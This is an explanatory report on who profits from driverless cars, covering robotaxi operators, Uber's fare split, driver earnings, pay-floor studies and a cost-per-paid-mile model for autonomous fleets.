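# Who profits from driverless cars: the commercial interests of ride-hailing platforms, data companies, car makers and public transport authorities

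## Who hopes to earn money from driverless cars, and what does each of them sell?

In a driverless car, software does all the driving, using cameras and other sensors. The main commercial use so far is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. Riders in a growing number of American and Chinese cities can order one by phone.

Robotaxis attract businesses because they need no driver, whose pay is the largest cost of an ordinary taxi ride, and because they record their surroundings and passengers. Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber have a stake in them, as do AV developers such as Waymo, which build the systems that drive autonomous vehicles (AVs). Car makers, investors, data companies and public transport authorities also have stakes, though they want rather different things.

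### Assisted, supervised and driverless

Many new cars have driver assistance, such as staying in lane and keeping their distance from the car ahead, but a person still drives. In supervised self-driving, the software drives while a person at the wheel watches the road and takes over if something goes wrong. A driverless car needs nobody at the wheel. The distinction is largely about convenience for a private owner, but a taxi company avoids paying a wage only if the car is driverless, because it has to pay a supervisor just as it has to pay a driver.

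Motional, a driverless-car developer that Hyundai controls, began testing its cars with Uber in Las Vegas in 2022, with safety monitors on board. According to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026), the two companies did not start offering rides with no one behind the wheel until 2 December 2026. Before that, running each car meant paying for a person as well as the sensors and computers.

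Other companies have gone through the same stage. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, started with human supervisors in its cars, according to CleanTechnica's *Apollo Go Reaches 20 Million Trips, 190 Million Fully Driverless Kilometers* (2026). When Waymo announced its entry into Germany, its first steps were to map streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). In Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said that Uber was live in seven cities and on track for 15 by the end of the year. The milestone includes launches with a "vehicle operator" on board, so some of those cities may not yet have saved any company a driver's wage.

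Robotaxis still rely on staff in an operations centre, who advise the car in situations that its software can't resolve with confidence. The industry calls this remote assistance. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data from the state's Public Utilities Commission to count 161,824 stops for this help in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. At that rate one person can presumably serve many cars, which is how operators save on labour.

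### One ride and the parties behind it

Suppose a visitor to Las Vegas orders an Uber and gets a driverless Hyundai Ioniq 5. Uber, the platform, finds the customer, sets or guides the fare, takes the payment and keeps part of it. Motional sells the driving, meaning the software and sensors that do the driver's job. It has no consumer app, so riders can reach its cars only through Uber. Hyundai sells the car. In the simplest arrangement, a car maker earns money once, at the sale, but Hyundai also controls Motional, which gives it a claim on whatever the driving turns out to be worth.

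A fleet operator parks, charges, cleans and repairs the cars, and almost any of the parties can take on this work. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber cleans and maintains the Waymo cars that riders book through its app, according to TechSpot. Insurers sell cover for the vehicles.

Financiers also hope to profit, by providing the money to build driverless cars before the cars can earn fares. In early 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion from investors at a valuation of $126 billion, according to its announcement, *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). In the autumn it borrowed another $5 billion, part of which will go on new cars, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). Shareholders do well only if Waymo grows enough to justify its valuation, while lenders expect interest regardless of how many passengers it carries.

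Pony.ai, a Chinese AV developer, passes much of this burden to others. 杨 (2026) explains in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* that Pony.ai's partners buy and operate the cars, while Pony.ai collects a technology licence fee over each car's life. 杨 writes that Uber and other partners have committed to more than 4,000 cars. But Pony.ai's own filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), describes a pipeline of more than 4,000 overseas cars still under negotiation.

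The Las Vegas ride also produces images of the street and records of how other road users behaved and where the passenger started and finished. A data company is a firm whose income depends on collecting, analysing or selling such data, whether to train AI, make maps, target advertising or price insurance. The ride doesn't require a separate data company, because the developer can keep the recordings and use them itself. Khosrowshahi told investors that launching in more markets speeds up data collection, and that the newer self-driving models rely on this data.

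The city, or whichever public authority controls the road, sells nothing in the usual sense. It supplies streets and permission to use them, which it can withdraw. California's Public Utilities Commission approved a large expansion of Waymo's service in August 2026. In November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways because its cars kept driving into active construction zones, and Waymo then dropped freeway trips across the country, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

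Baidu has had a longer interruption in Wuhan, the city it had mostly relied on to show that its driverless cars were commercially viable. Many of its cars stalled there in late March 2026, and commercial service stopped across the city. Some service resumed after months of corrective work, but in November Baidu was still running road tests before a staged return, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

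### Who does what

These are roles, and one company can hold several of them. The four best-known names have made quite different choices.

| Role | Waymo | Tesla | Uber | Baidu (Apollo Go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Its own | Its own | Partners' | Its own |
| Car | Bought from car makers | Its own | Partners' | Its own model, the RT6 |
| Care of the fleet | Its own responsibility, with Uber doing the work in Austin and Atlanta | Its own | Some partners' cars | Its own in China, partners abroad |
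| App | Its own, and Uber's in Austin and Atlanta | Its own | Its own | Its own in China, with Uber and Lyft as partners in London |

Tesla is the most self-contained. It builds the Model Y, writes the software and runs the service, so in principle it keeps the whole fare. In July 2026 it also began building the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, which the general public cannot use yet. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, buys vehicles from other manufacturers, including vans from Zeekr, and fits them with computers and sensors (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

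Uber has no driving system of its own and has signed up many companies that do, including Nuro, Zoox, Wayve, Baidu and Pony.ai. Uber (2025) described the goal as a "hybrid future", with human drivers and robotaxis in a single marketplace. Khosrowshahi expects several developers to succeed, as several AI companies have. Uber's role as a shared platform depends on this, because it would have much less to offer if one developer with its own app dominated the market.

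In China, Baidu runs a robotaxi service under its own name. Abroad, Chinese robotaxi firms have mostly supplied the technology and worked with car makers, platforms and local fleet operators, which spares them the full cost of owning the cars, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026).

### Some terms for the accounts

**Gross bookings** are what customers pay through a platform before money goes to drivers, taxes and insurers. Uber's came to $59.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). The figure includes food deliveries as well as rides, but excludes tips (Fortune, 2024).

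**Take rate** is the share of the fare that the platform keeps, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it is defined. Uber's revenue in the same quarter was $14.8 billion, or about 25% of gross bookings, compared with about 27% a year earlier, calculated from figures in Fortune (2025). The drop doesn't necessarily mean that Uber now keeps a smaller share of each ride, because the totals mix rides with deliveries, and revenue also shifts when Uber changes its business model in some market, as ANI's *Uber Q2* (2026) mentions for the second quarter.

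A **paid mile** is a mile driven with a paying passenger on board, and an **empty mile** is one driven without. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and Hubbard reports that 47.9% of those miles were driven with no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Total mileage rose 18% while the number of rides fell 3%. Hubbard suggests this could be due to a fleet that grew faster than demand, cars moving into position for new areas, or an uneven return to the freeways after an earlier pause, but the data do not show which. Ordinary taxis also run empty between customers. A ride-hailing driver usually bears that expense, but a robotaxi company has no driver to pass it to.

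**Utilisation** is the share of a vehicle's time or mileage that earns a fare, though companies often give trips per day instead. Khosrowshahi said that robotaxis on Uber often make between the mid-20s and the low 30s of trips a day. This figure calls for some care, because Uber is offering developers steady demand. Utilisation depends heavily on fleet size. With too few cars, passengers wait longer and cars drive further to pick them up, and 虎嗅网 points out that too many cars spread the same orders over more vehicles.

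### How large the business is

Waymo is the clear leader in the United States, with service in 15 cities. Its recall filings of November 2026 cover 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers takes to be the entire fleet. The number of weekly trips is less certain. A Waymo spokesperson put it at "over half a million" on 17 November, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026), but Waymo had already announced 500,000 in March. The California regulator's data provide a more reliable minimum of about 357,000 rides a week in September, counting that state alone.

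Half a million trips a week across 4,488 cars is about 16 per car per day, well below the numbers Khosrowshahi quotes. The comparison is rough because the recall count may include cars that are testing or waiting to enter service. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Judging by the November filings, it will have trouble meeting the 2026 target.

Apollo Go is the largest operator in China. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter, with a peak of more than 350,000 a week in March, when the Wuhan trouble began. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), Baidu's third-quarter results report 30 cities and about 34 million autonomous kilometres but no total for rides, so the March peak is a poor guide to Apollo Go's present size.

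Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year. Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). Neither company makes a profit. Pony.ai had an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $44.6 million.

Tesla's service is easier to measure by the places it covers than by its number of cars. TechSpot lists driverless rides in five cities in Texas and three in Florida. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage around the end of October, about the area of Tesla's whole Houston zone, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

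Uber expects to have about 700 fully autonomous cars on its app by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Most of the 700 are probably Waymo's. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had more than 300 cars in Austin and more than 200 in Atlanta in September, all available through Uber (reproduced in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026).

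Uber handles roughly 300 million trips a week, including deliveries. Khosrowshahi put the robotaxi share at under 0.5%, and it is probably much lower. If all 700 cars made 30 trips a day, they would account for 147,000 trips a week, or about one in every 2,000.

Nearly all of Uber's trips still depend on a human driver or courier, and investors are putting money into robotaxis because of what they expect to happen later. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, has said that autonomous vehicles "have a trajectory to being a more profitable business for us" than rides with human drivers. Waymo's shareholders are counting on large profits from the same rides, but the platform and the developer have to divide each fare. Car makers would like to sell many vehicles, while fleet owners would rather buy fewer and keep each one busy all day. A city might prefer less traffic overall. Which of these parties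 gain if cars no longer need drivers, and are their interests compatible?

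## Where does the money from an ordinary ride-hailing fare go?

When a rider pays $20 for a trip with a human driver, most of the money goes to the driver, who has to cover the cost of running the car. The platform pays for insurance and card processing out of its share, and its profit is fairly small. Uber's quarterly results include only some of these amounts, so breaking down a single fare requires some assumptions.

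### Dividing $20

Uber reports its ride business, Mobility, separately from delivery and freight. In the second quarter of 2026, Mobility had gross bookings of about $28.99 billion and revenue of $7.36 billion, according to Pulse 2.0's *Uber Adds More First-Time Users Than Any Period In Five Years*. Revenue was therefore 25.4% of bookings, or about $5.10 of a $20 fare. Most of the other $14.90 went to drivers, and the rest went to taxes, tolls and similar charges.

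Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) report an operating margin of 7.6% of bookings for Mobility, or about $1.50 on $20 of bookings. The remaining $3.60 of Uber's revenue goes to insurance, payment processing, customer support, marketing and staff.

The $1.50 slightly overstates Uber's profit. In 2026, Uber adopted a new profit measure for its business units that excludes items such as restructuring charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber Swaps Business Unit Profit Metric Used in Financial Reports* (2026). The units' profits also exclude some company-wide costs. At the reported margins, Mobility and Delivery together made about $3.2 billion in the quarter, but Uber's total on a similar measure was $2.1 billion. Spread over all bookings, the difference is nearly 40 cents on a $20 fare.

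The driver's share is harder to estimate because Uber reports drivers' and couriers' earnings together, at over $25 billion for the quarter. If couriers received a fifth of delivery bookings, ride drivers would have earned about $19.5 billion, or 67% of Mobility bookings. The earnings total may include tips, which bookings leave out, so $13 of a $20 fare seems a reasonable round figure.

| Part of the fare | Amount | Basis |
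|---|---|---|
| Driver | $13.00 | Assumed, after a check against total driver and courier earnings |
| Taxes, tolls and public fees | $1.90 | Assumed |
| Insurance bought by the platform | $2.00 | Assumed |
| Payment processing and customer support | $0.80 | Assumed |
| Marketing, engineering and other running costs | $0.80 | Assumed |
| Platform's operating profit | $1.50 | Reported, as a worldwide average |

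The last four rows add up to the reported $5.10 of revenue. These figures are averages across very different markets and products. For example, a trip in Uber Black, the premium service, costs more than 15 times as much as an average ride on Moto, Uber's motorbike service.

The insurance row is probably the least certain, because the cover a platform must carry depends on local law. According to CalMatters' *Uber passed an insurance law in California* (2026), Uber lobbied in California to lower the cover required for accidents involving uninsured and underinsured motorists, and a consumer group alleges that the company misled lawmakers before they passed an insurance bill in 2025. Uber has been using its insurance savings to lower fares, particularly in California. Prices fell the most in Los Angeles, San Francisco and a few other markets, and the number of trips in those two cities grew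 much faster than in the rest of the country. Riders therefore seem to get some of the benefit, although lower cover could also leave an injured passenger with less compensation.

### Why nobody agrees on the take rate

A driver who sees that the passenger paid $20 and that their own earnings were $13 may reasonably conclude that 35% of the fare went elsewhere. Uber can reply that it makes less than 8%, and both figures are consistent with the ride above.

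| What counts as the platform's take | Amount | Share of the fare |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the driver doesn't receive | $7.00 | 35% |
| Revenue | $5.10 | About 25% |
| Revenue after insurance | $3.10 | About 16% |
| Operating profit | $1.50 | About 8% |

The official measure is "revenue margin", which Uber's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the American securities regulator, defines as revenue as a percentage of gross bookings. Mobility revenue includes some income from advertising and financial partnerships, so not all of it comes from fares.

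Much of the disagreement is over insurance. Platforms see it as a cost they pass on to an insurer, while drivers see it as money that the passenger paid but they never received, for a policy the platform chose. A take rate that includes insurance is a poor guide to who is gaining. If the premium in the example falls by $1 and Uber cuts the fare to $19, its revenue drops to $4.10 and its take rate falls from about 25% to about 22%, but the driver still gets $13 and Uber still makes $1.50. If Uber keeps the dollar instead, its take rate doesn't change, but its profit on the ride rises by two-thirds.

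Accounting can change Uber's reported revenue even when everyone pays and receives the same amounts. Until 2026, Uber's British ride business counted the driver's payment as a cost, so its revenue included the driver's share of the fare. Uber now subtracts that payment before calculating revenue. In the $20 example, leaving out taxes, revenue would be $18.10 under the old method and $5.10 under the new one. The old method helps explain why Britain accounted for $10.6 billion of Uber's $52.0 billion revenue in 2025, as listed in Uber's *Segment Information and Geographic Information* (2026).

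The change reduced revenue by $1.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Mobility's revenue margin fell by nearly five percentage points from a year earlier, and Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, attributed about four of them to Britain. He attributed the rest to deliberate spending, largely on cheaper services such as Moto in Brazil. On Uber's earnings call, he asked investors to look instead at a "net" take rate in the company's quarterly filing, which he described as broadly stable.

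A stable average could still hide big differences between rides. Uber reports that premium trips by business customers bring in nearly twice the gross bookings of a trip on UberX, its standard service. They also bring in four times the contribution profit, a measure of what a trip earns before general overheads, so that profit is roughly twice as large a share of the fare. A driver who mostly gets one kind of ride may have good reason to distrust a worldwide average.

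Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets*, blame drivers' low pay on a combination of low fares per kilometre, high commissions and too many drivers competing for the same passengers. Even when the platform takes a modest share of the fare, drivers can earn little if fares are low or they spend half the day waiting. The researchers also point out that platforms don't disclose the data outsiders would need to check this.

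### What the driver has left

The driver's $13 is not all wages. Augustin Wegsheider of the consultancy BCG puts the cost of ordinary ride-hailing at $2 to $3 a mile, according to The Economist's *The trillion-dollar robotaxi race*. At $2.50 a mile, a $20 fare pays for a trip of about 8 miles. If the driver also travels 5 empty miles to reach the passenger and move on afterwards, the total is 13 miles.

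Wegsheider also estimates that a personal car costs about $1 a mile. At that rate, the car would use up the whole $13. But most private cars are parked nearly all the time, so their owners spread the fixed costs over relatively few miles. A full-time driver can spread them over many more, so a more plausible assumption is 40 cents a mile: 15 cents for fuel, 15 cents for depreciation (the value the car loses with use and age) and 10 cents for maintenance and tyres.

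Over 13 miles, fuel comes to $1.95, depreciation to another $1.95, and maintenance to $1.30. That leaves the driver with $7.80 before income tax, a phone contract and any private insurance.

The Economist reports that human drivers account for an estimated 50 to 70% of the cost of a traditional ride-hailing service, though it doesn't give a source for the range. In the example, the driver receives about 70% of the cost of the ride, if cost means the fare minus Uber's profit, but the wage alone is 42%. A company that removed the driver would save the $7.80 wage, but the robotaxi's owner would still have to pay the other $5.20 in car expenses, and a robotaxi may well cost more to buy and maintain.

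The split depends heavily on the cost of the car. At 30 cents a mile the wage would be $9.10, and at 60 cents it would be $5.20. A robotaxi company therefore saves more in wages by replacing a driver whose car is old and economical than one whose car is new and expensive, even if the platform pays both the same.

### How waiting eats into pay

A driver's hourly earnings depend mostly on the number of rides completed. With two of these $20 rides in an hour, the driver would take in $26 and keep $15.60 after the costs of the car. With one ride and the rest of the hour spent parked, the driver would take in $13 and keep $7.80.

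That gap may help explain why platforms and drivers describe the same job so differently. Ghasemi and colleagues write that platforms often advertise earnings of $25 to $35 an hour, while earlier research put drivers' net pay at $5.72 to $10.46. The advertised range could be what a busy driver takes in before expenses, and the lower range what a driver keeps after waiting a lot and paying for a car. However, the two ranges may cover different places and times, and estimates of net pay vary with the expenses researchers deduct.

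Several governments have tried to set a minimum for drivers' pay. California's Proposition 22, passed in 2020, guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage, but Ghasemi and colleagues cite research that found drivers' net income stayed well below the state minimum after the law took effect. New York City went further and required platforms to pay at least $17.22 an hour after expenses, roughly equivalent to the $15 state minimum wage in 2019 once payroll taxes are included.

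The economists James Parrott and Michael Reich used the platforms' administrative data to simulate the New York rule. They expected passengers to wait only slightly longer and calculated that a very small rise in fares would compensate the platforms for the higher pay.

The rule raised drivers' incomes, according to Ghasemi and colleagues, but the higher pay also attracted more drivers, so each completed fewer trips. Uber and Lyft raised fares, which reduced demand. They also began locking some drivers out of the app at certain times, and part-time drivers in particular lost work. Parrott and Reich's forecast therefore looks somewhat too optimistic about side effects, though Ghasemi and colleagues' brief account doesn't measure how large those effects were.

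To see why this happens, Ghasemi and colleagues simulated Amsterdam with 2,000 travellers and 200 potential drivers. Each traveller chose every day between two ride-hailing platforms and public transport. Each driver chose between driving and another job at €12 an hour. The platforms competed on fares and took a 20% commission. If a driver earned less than the pay floor, the platform had to pay the difference.

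| Pay floor, without lockouts | Fare per km | Average wait for a ride |
|---|---|---|
| None | €1.40 | 3.5 minutes |
| €9.60 an hour | €1.20 | 4.4 minutes |
| €12.00 an hour | €1.20 | 2.4 minutes |
| €14.40 an hour | €1.60 | 2.0 minutes |

With no floor, drivers earned about €12.50 an hour, just above what the other job paid. A floor of €12 brought in many more drivers but didn't raise their average income. Passengers waited less because more idle cars were nearby. Only the highest floor increased pay noticeably, to about €14.20, and it severely reduced the platforms' profits.

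When the platforms could lock drivers out on some days, they recovered much of their profit and the remaining drivers earned more, but other drivers lost their work and passengers got a worse service. The simulation covers only four hours of each morning and assumes that traffic moves at a constant speed, so its euro amounts shouldn't be applied to a real city. But it is believable that a platform benefits from idle drivers while it doesn't have to pay them and wants fewer once it does, and this resembles what happened in New York.

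### Why human drivers suit a platform

Human drivers supply the cars, so the platform doesn't have to buy them. Uber's long-lived assets, such as equipment and buildings, were worth only about $3.0 billion at the end of 2025, and a million cars at $25,000 each would cost $25 billion. Drivers also take on the risk that a car breaks down or loses value faster than expected. They wash the car and find somewhere to park it overnight, and this work doesn't appear in the platform's accounts.

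Demand for rides rises and falls through the day, so a company with its own fleet has to decide how much of the peak to serve. If it has enough cars for Saturday night, many will stand idle on Tuesday morning. Human drivers mostly solve this problem for the platform, because they log on when they expect to earn money and go home when it gets quiet. Uber reports that its network remained reliable through large spikes in demand during the 2026 football World Cup, with a record number of active drivers over the quarter.

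Many of Uber's drivers and couriers presumably work only part-time. The $25 billion they earned in the second quarter averaged about $190 a week for each of 10.2 million people. Low wages in some countries also lower that average. Uber can also fill some of the gaps between rides with deliveries, because the same person can often carry passengers at one time and meals at another.

The arrangement works best for the platform where people have few better options. De Ruijter and colleagues found in an earlier simulation, summarised by Ghasemi and colleagues, that ride-hailing platforms thrive on economic inequality because they depend on cheap labour and passengers in a hurry.

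But drivers are also free to leave. In Brazil, Uber's largest market by number of trips, several food delivery companies have been competing for the motorbike riders who also carry Uber's passengers. Khosrowshahi told investors that the cost of securing those riders had "gone up pretty significantly", and Uber has been moving money from passenger discounts to driver incentives.

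## What does a ride cost once the driver is gone?

Taking the driver out of the $20 ride saves about $7.80 in wages, but the robotaxi's owner has to buy a more expensive car and pay other people to clean it, charge it and help it when something goes wrong. Whether the ride gets cheaper depends largely on how many paying passengers each car carries in a day.

### The costs that replace the wage

In late 2025 The Economist reported estimates that each of Waymo's cars, electric Jaguars with added sensors and computers, cost $130,000 to $200,000. The owner has to borrow that money or raise it from shareholders, and the financing costs the same even when the car is parked.

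The cars also need somewhere to go between rides. According to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026), Waymo's San Francisco service has relied mostly on one depot in the southeast of the city, where staff charge, clean and repair the cars. Depots seem expensive enough to slow a launch, since Uber is using part of a planned $10 billion investment in autonomous vehicles to help its partners with property and fleet operations.

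Insurance, remote assistance and up-to-date street maps also cost money. So does research, which is by far the hardest cost to assign to a ride. If a developer spends $3 billion a year on research and provides half a million rides a week, research costs about $115 a ride. With ten times as many rides, it costs $11.50 a ride, and with a hundred times as many, $1.15. Unit economics leaves research out because an extra ride doesn't require more of it.

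The table gives a plausible yearly budget for one robotaxi, excluding research spending. All the amounts are assumptions, chosen to add up to a round $60,000.

| Yearly fixed cost of one car | Amount |
|---|---|
| Vehicle and sensors ($100,000 over five years) | $20,000 |
| Financing | $4,000 |
| Depot space and chargers | $8,000 |
| Cleaning and inspection | $9,000 |
| Remote assistance | $7,000 |
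| Insurance | $8,000 |
| Mapping, data connection and local support | $4,000 |

Electricity, tyres and repairs come on top and rise with the distance driven. For these, 30 cents a mile is a reasonable guess.

### Cost per paid mile

Passengers pay only for the miles they ride, so those miles have to cover everything else:

c = F / (365·m·(1−e)) + v / (1−e)

Here c is the cost per paid mile, F the yearly fixed cost of one car, m the miles it drives each day, e the share of those miles that are empty, and v the running cost per mile. The first term divides the fixed cost by the number of paid miles in a year. The second is larger than v because it also includes each paid mile's share of the electricity and wear from empty miles.

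Suppose a driverless car has fixed costs of $60,000 a year (F) and costs $0.30 a mile to run (v). If it drives 150 miles a day (m) and 40% of those miles are unpaid (e), it covers 54,750 miles a year, and passengers pay for 32,850 of them. Fixed costs then come to $1.83 per paid mile and running costs to $0.50, or $2.33 in total.

In the human-driven example, the driver received $13 for an 8-mile trip and the platform spent $2 on insurance, a total of about $1.88 a mile. If taxes, payment processing and the platform's other costs stay the same, the robotaxi has to cost less than that to save money, but it costs $2.33 a mile.

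If the car drives 300 miles a day instead, the fixed cost per paid mile halves and the total falls to $1.41. With no change in hardware or staff, the robotaxi is now much cheaper per paid mile than a car with a human driver.

| Miles driven per day | 20% empty | 30% empty | 40% empty | 50% empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.43 | $2.78 | $3.24 | $3.89 |
| 150 | $1.74 | $1.99 | $2.33 | $2.79 |
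| 300 | $1.06 | $1.21 | $1.41 | $1.70 |

Doubling the daily mileage lowers the cost per mile by the same amount as halving F, so an operator whose cars drive twice as far can spend twice as much on owning and looking after each one for the same cost per mile. Empty miles affect both terms, so when the empty share rises from 40% to 50%, the cost per paid mile goes up by a fifth, however far the car drives.

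The formula somewhat understates the cost per mile of a heavily used car, because a car that covers 110,000 miles a year won't last as long. If the busy car lasted three years instead of five, its cost per paid mile would be about $1.62 rather than $1.41. An operator can also increase m by letting its cars drive around empty, which raises the empty share too. This may partly explain why Waymo's empty share in California rose from 41.1% to 47.9% in the third quarter of 2026. With the example's other values unchanged, that rise adds 31 cents to the cost of each paid mile.

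### How busy robotaxis are

Khosrowshahi says that daily trips per robotaxi on Uber are often in the mid-20s to low 30s, compared with an average of about 16 across Waymo's fleet. If a ride is 6 miles long and 40% of miles are driven empty, a ride costs about $13.30 at 16 trips a day and $8.90 at 28, based on the budget above.

That difference is more than half the wage in the $20 example, so it matters a lot which number is typical. Uber's larger customer base may keep the cars busier, but "often" isn't an average, and short city-centre trips raise the count without adding many paid miles. Waymo's average may be too low if it includes test cars.

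Waymo's cars were driving 6 million miles a week without a driver in late November 2026, according to FutureSearch. That is about 191 miles a day for each of 4,488 cars, somewhat more than in the example. At that mileage, and with California's empty share of 48%, the formula gives $2.23 per paid mile. Waymo would have to cut the empty share to 38% to reach $1.88 at the same mileage. These results depend on an assumed F, and Waymo's real F may be much higher.

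Batteries limit how many miles a car can drive each day. Afèche and colleagues calculate that a Jaguar with a 250-mile range, driven continuously at 30 to 40 miles an hour, runs down in about six hours. Charging it back to 80% takes around an hour even with a fast charger, and each visit to the depot also includes cleaning and safety checks. If the operator keeps the battery between 20% and 80%, the car can drive only about 150 miles between visits.

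The paper then models which cars an operator should send to charge, and when. Each part of the city has a battery threshold below which an empty car should return to the depot. Near the depot, it can make sense for a car to go back with plenty of charge left because the detour is short. A car with a low battery shouldn't drive to a busy district far from the depot, where it could serve only a few passengers before making a long empty trip back.

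In a test on New York taxi records from 2025, taking battery levels into account raised profit by at least 10.5% over a policy that mostly ignored them. Simple rules achieved more than 80% of that gain. Human drivers make such decisions alone, and often badly, but the platform doesn't pay for their mistakes.

Khosrowshahi conceded that autonomous cars are currently "to some extent" slower than human drivers. A slower car completes fewer rides in a busy hour, when it could earn the most.

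### Friday night and Tuesday morning

An average of 150 or 300 miles a day doesn't show how unevenly people travel. A robotaxi company that buys enough cars to serve everybody on Friday and Saturday nights may need the last few only then. If one of these cars drives 150 miles on each of those nights, it covers 15,600 miles a year, of which 9,360 are paid. Its cost per paid mile is $6.91, about three times that of a car used every day.

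Human drivers can go home when demand is low, but a robotaxi's owner still has about $164 a day in fixed costs when the car stands idle.

Automation reduces the number of cars a city needs at the peak. *Economic and environmental benefits of automated electric vehicle ride-hailing services* (2024) simulated replacing New York's 13,437 yellow taxis and found that 8,100 automated cars, 40% fewer, could cover the busiest periods. The simulation covered a week of carrying passengers, driving to pickups and waiting. Central control helps because it can assign each car trips that start near where its previous one ended.

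An earlier study arrived at only 4,627 cars, but it focused on Manhattan, where about 90% of trips start and the next passenger is usually close. Serving the other 10% means longer empty drives between passengers. The two studies used different methods, so the outer boroughs don't explain the whole gap, but those longer drives may help explain why robotaxi companies start in dense districts and expand carefully.

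An operator with too few cars for Friday night can let passengers wait, raise prices or leave the extra demand to human drivers. Spare cars on Tuesday are less of a waste if the company uses the quiet hours to charge and clean them. Deliveries could also help. Ford executives once considered such off-peak work critical to making an autonomous fleet profitable, according to Niedermeyer (2019), in *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis*.

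According to The Economist, Waymo has mostly put small fleets into several cities rather than saturating one. Each car then has plenty of customers, but the approach stops working once the company wants to serve most of a city's demand.

The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) concludes that robotaxis and human-driven cars are likely to share the roads for some time, because their cost structures suit them to different services. That seems right while a robotaxi's fixed costs stay high. If F in the example fell to $15,000, the weekend car would cost about $2.10 per paid mile, and keeping it for two nights a week would seem much more reasonable.

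### An early estimate from San Francisco

Companies once expected much larger savings. In 2019 General Motors, which then owned the robotaxi developer Cruise, estimated that the price of ride-hailing would drop from around $3 a mile to about $1 without a driver, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019). The theory was that almost everyone would use robotaxis at that price.

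Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this idea with data on car ownership and taxi companies in San Francisco. Their 2019 preprint put the cost of a robotaxi at $1.58 to $6.01 a mile, against 72 cents for a privately owned car. *Study Says Autonomous Taxis Will Cost Users More Than Car Ownership* (The Truth About Cars, 2020) reports a later comparison with a used car at 52 cents a mile, which made even the cheapest robotaxi three times as expensive.

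The published version, *Autonomous taxis & public health* (Nunes and Hernandez, 2020), calculates two ways a driverless taxi could match the cost of an owned car. Utilisation would have to rise from 52% to 100%, with the operator also accepting a profit of 17 cents a mile instead of 27. Alternatively, strangers could share rides, which would have to raise the average number of people in the car from 1.67 to 2.2, or to 2.92 if the operator offered a further discount to persuade people to share.

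Several of the assumptions, which Niedermeyer lists, now look dated.

| Assumption in the preprint | Value | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $15,000 | Robotaxis have cost several times as much |
| Taxi medallion (a licence to run a cab) | $250,000 | Waymo operates under state permits instead |
| Insurance | $9,600 a year | Claims data suggest that it could be cheaper |
| Remote oversight | $211,662 a year | Cars drive themselves and ask for help occasionally |
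| Utilisation | 52% | Very little, judging by California |

The first two errors skew the cost estimate in opposite directions. The vehicle price, which the researchers themselves called unrealistically low, makes the estimate too low. Charging a robotaxi for a medallion makes it too high, and Niedermeyer expected supporters of the technology to object to that charge.

The Economist cites research by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo's cars generated 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo has an interest in that result, though Swiss Re has some reason to get it right. Fewer claims should eventually lower premiums, but insurance at $8,000 a year adds only 24 cents to each paid mile in the example, so even a very safe car would save little this way.

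Nunes and Hernandez's assumption about utilisation has proved the most accurate. Waymo's cars in California had a passenger on board for 52.1% of their miles in the third quarter of 2026, almost exactly the figure the two took from ordinary taxis. The definitions may differ, but removing the driver doesn't seem to have reduced the share of empty miles much.

The study examined whether robotaxis could replace private cars, which is much harder than competing with ride-hailing. A cost of $1.58 a mile was about half of what General Motors said people were paying for ride-hailing at the time. By the researchers' figures, a well-run fleet had a good chance of competing on cost with taxis but almost none with an old car that its owner drives without pay.

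### What remote assistance costs

Nunes and Hernandez allowed $211,662 a year for remote oversight, or about $24 for every hour of the year. According to Axios, they concluded that robotaxis could compete with older cars only if the remote staff earned well below the minimum wage. But the number of cars each person oversees matters much more than the wage. The next table divides the same yearly sum among different numbers of cars, each driving 32,850 paid miles a year as before.

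| Cars per person on duty | Yearly cost per car | Cost per paid mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $211,662 | $6.44 |
| 10 | $21,166 | $0.64 |
| 30 | $7,055 | $0.21 |
| 100 | $2,117 | $0.06 |

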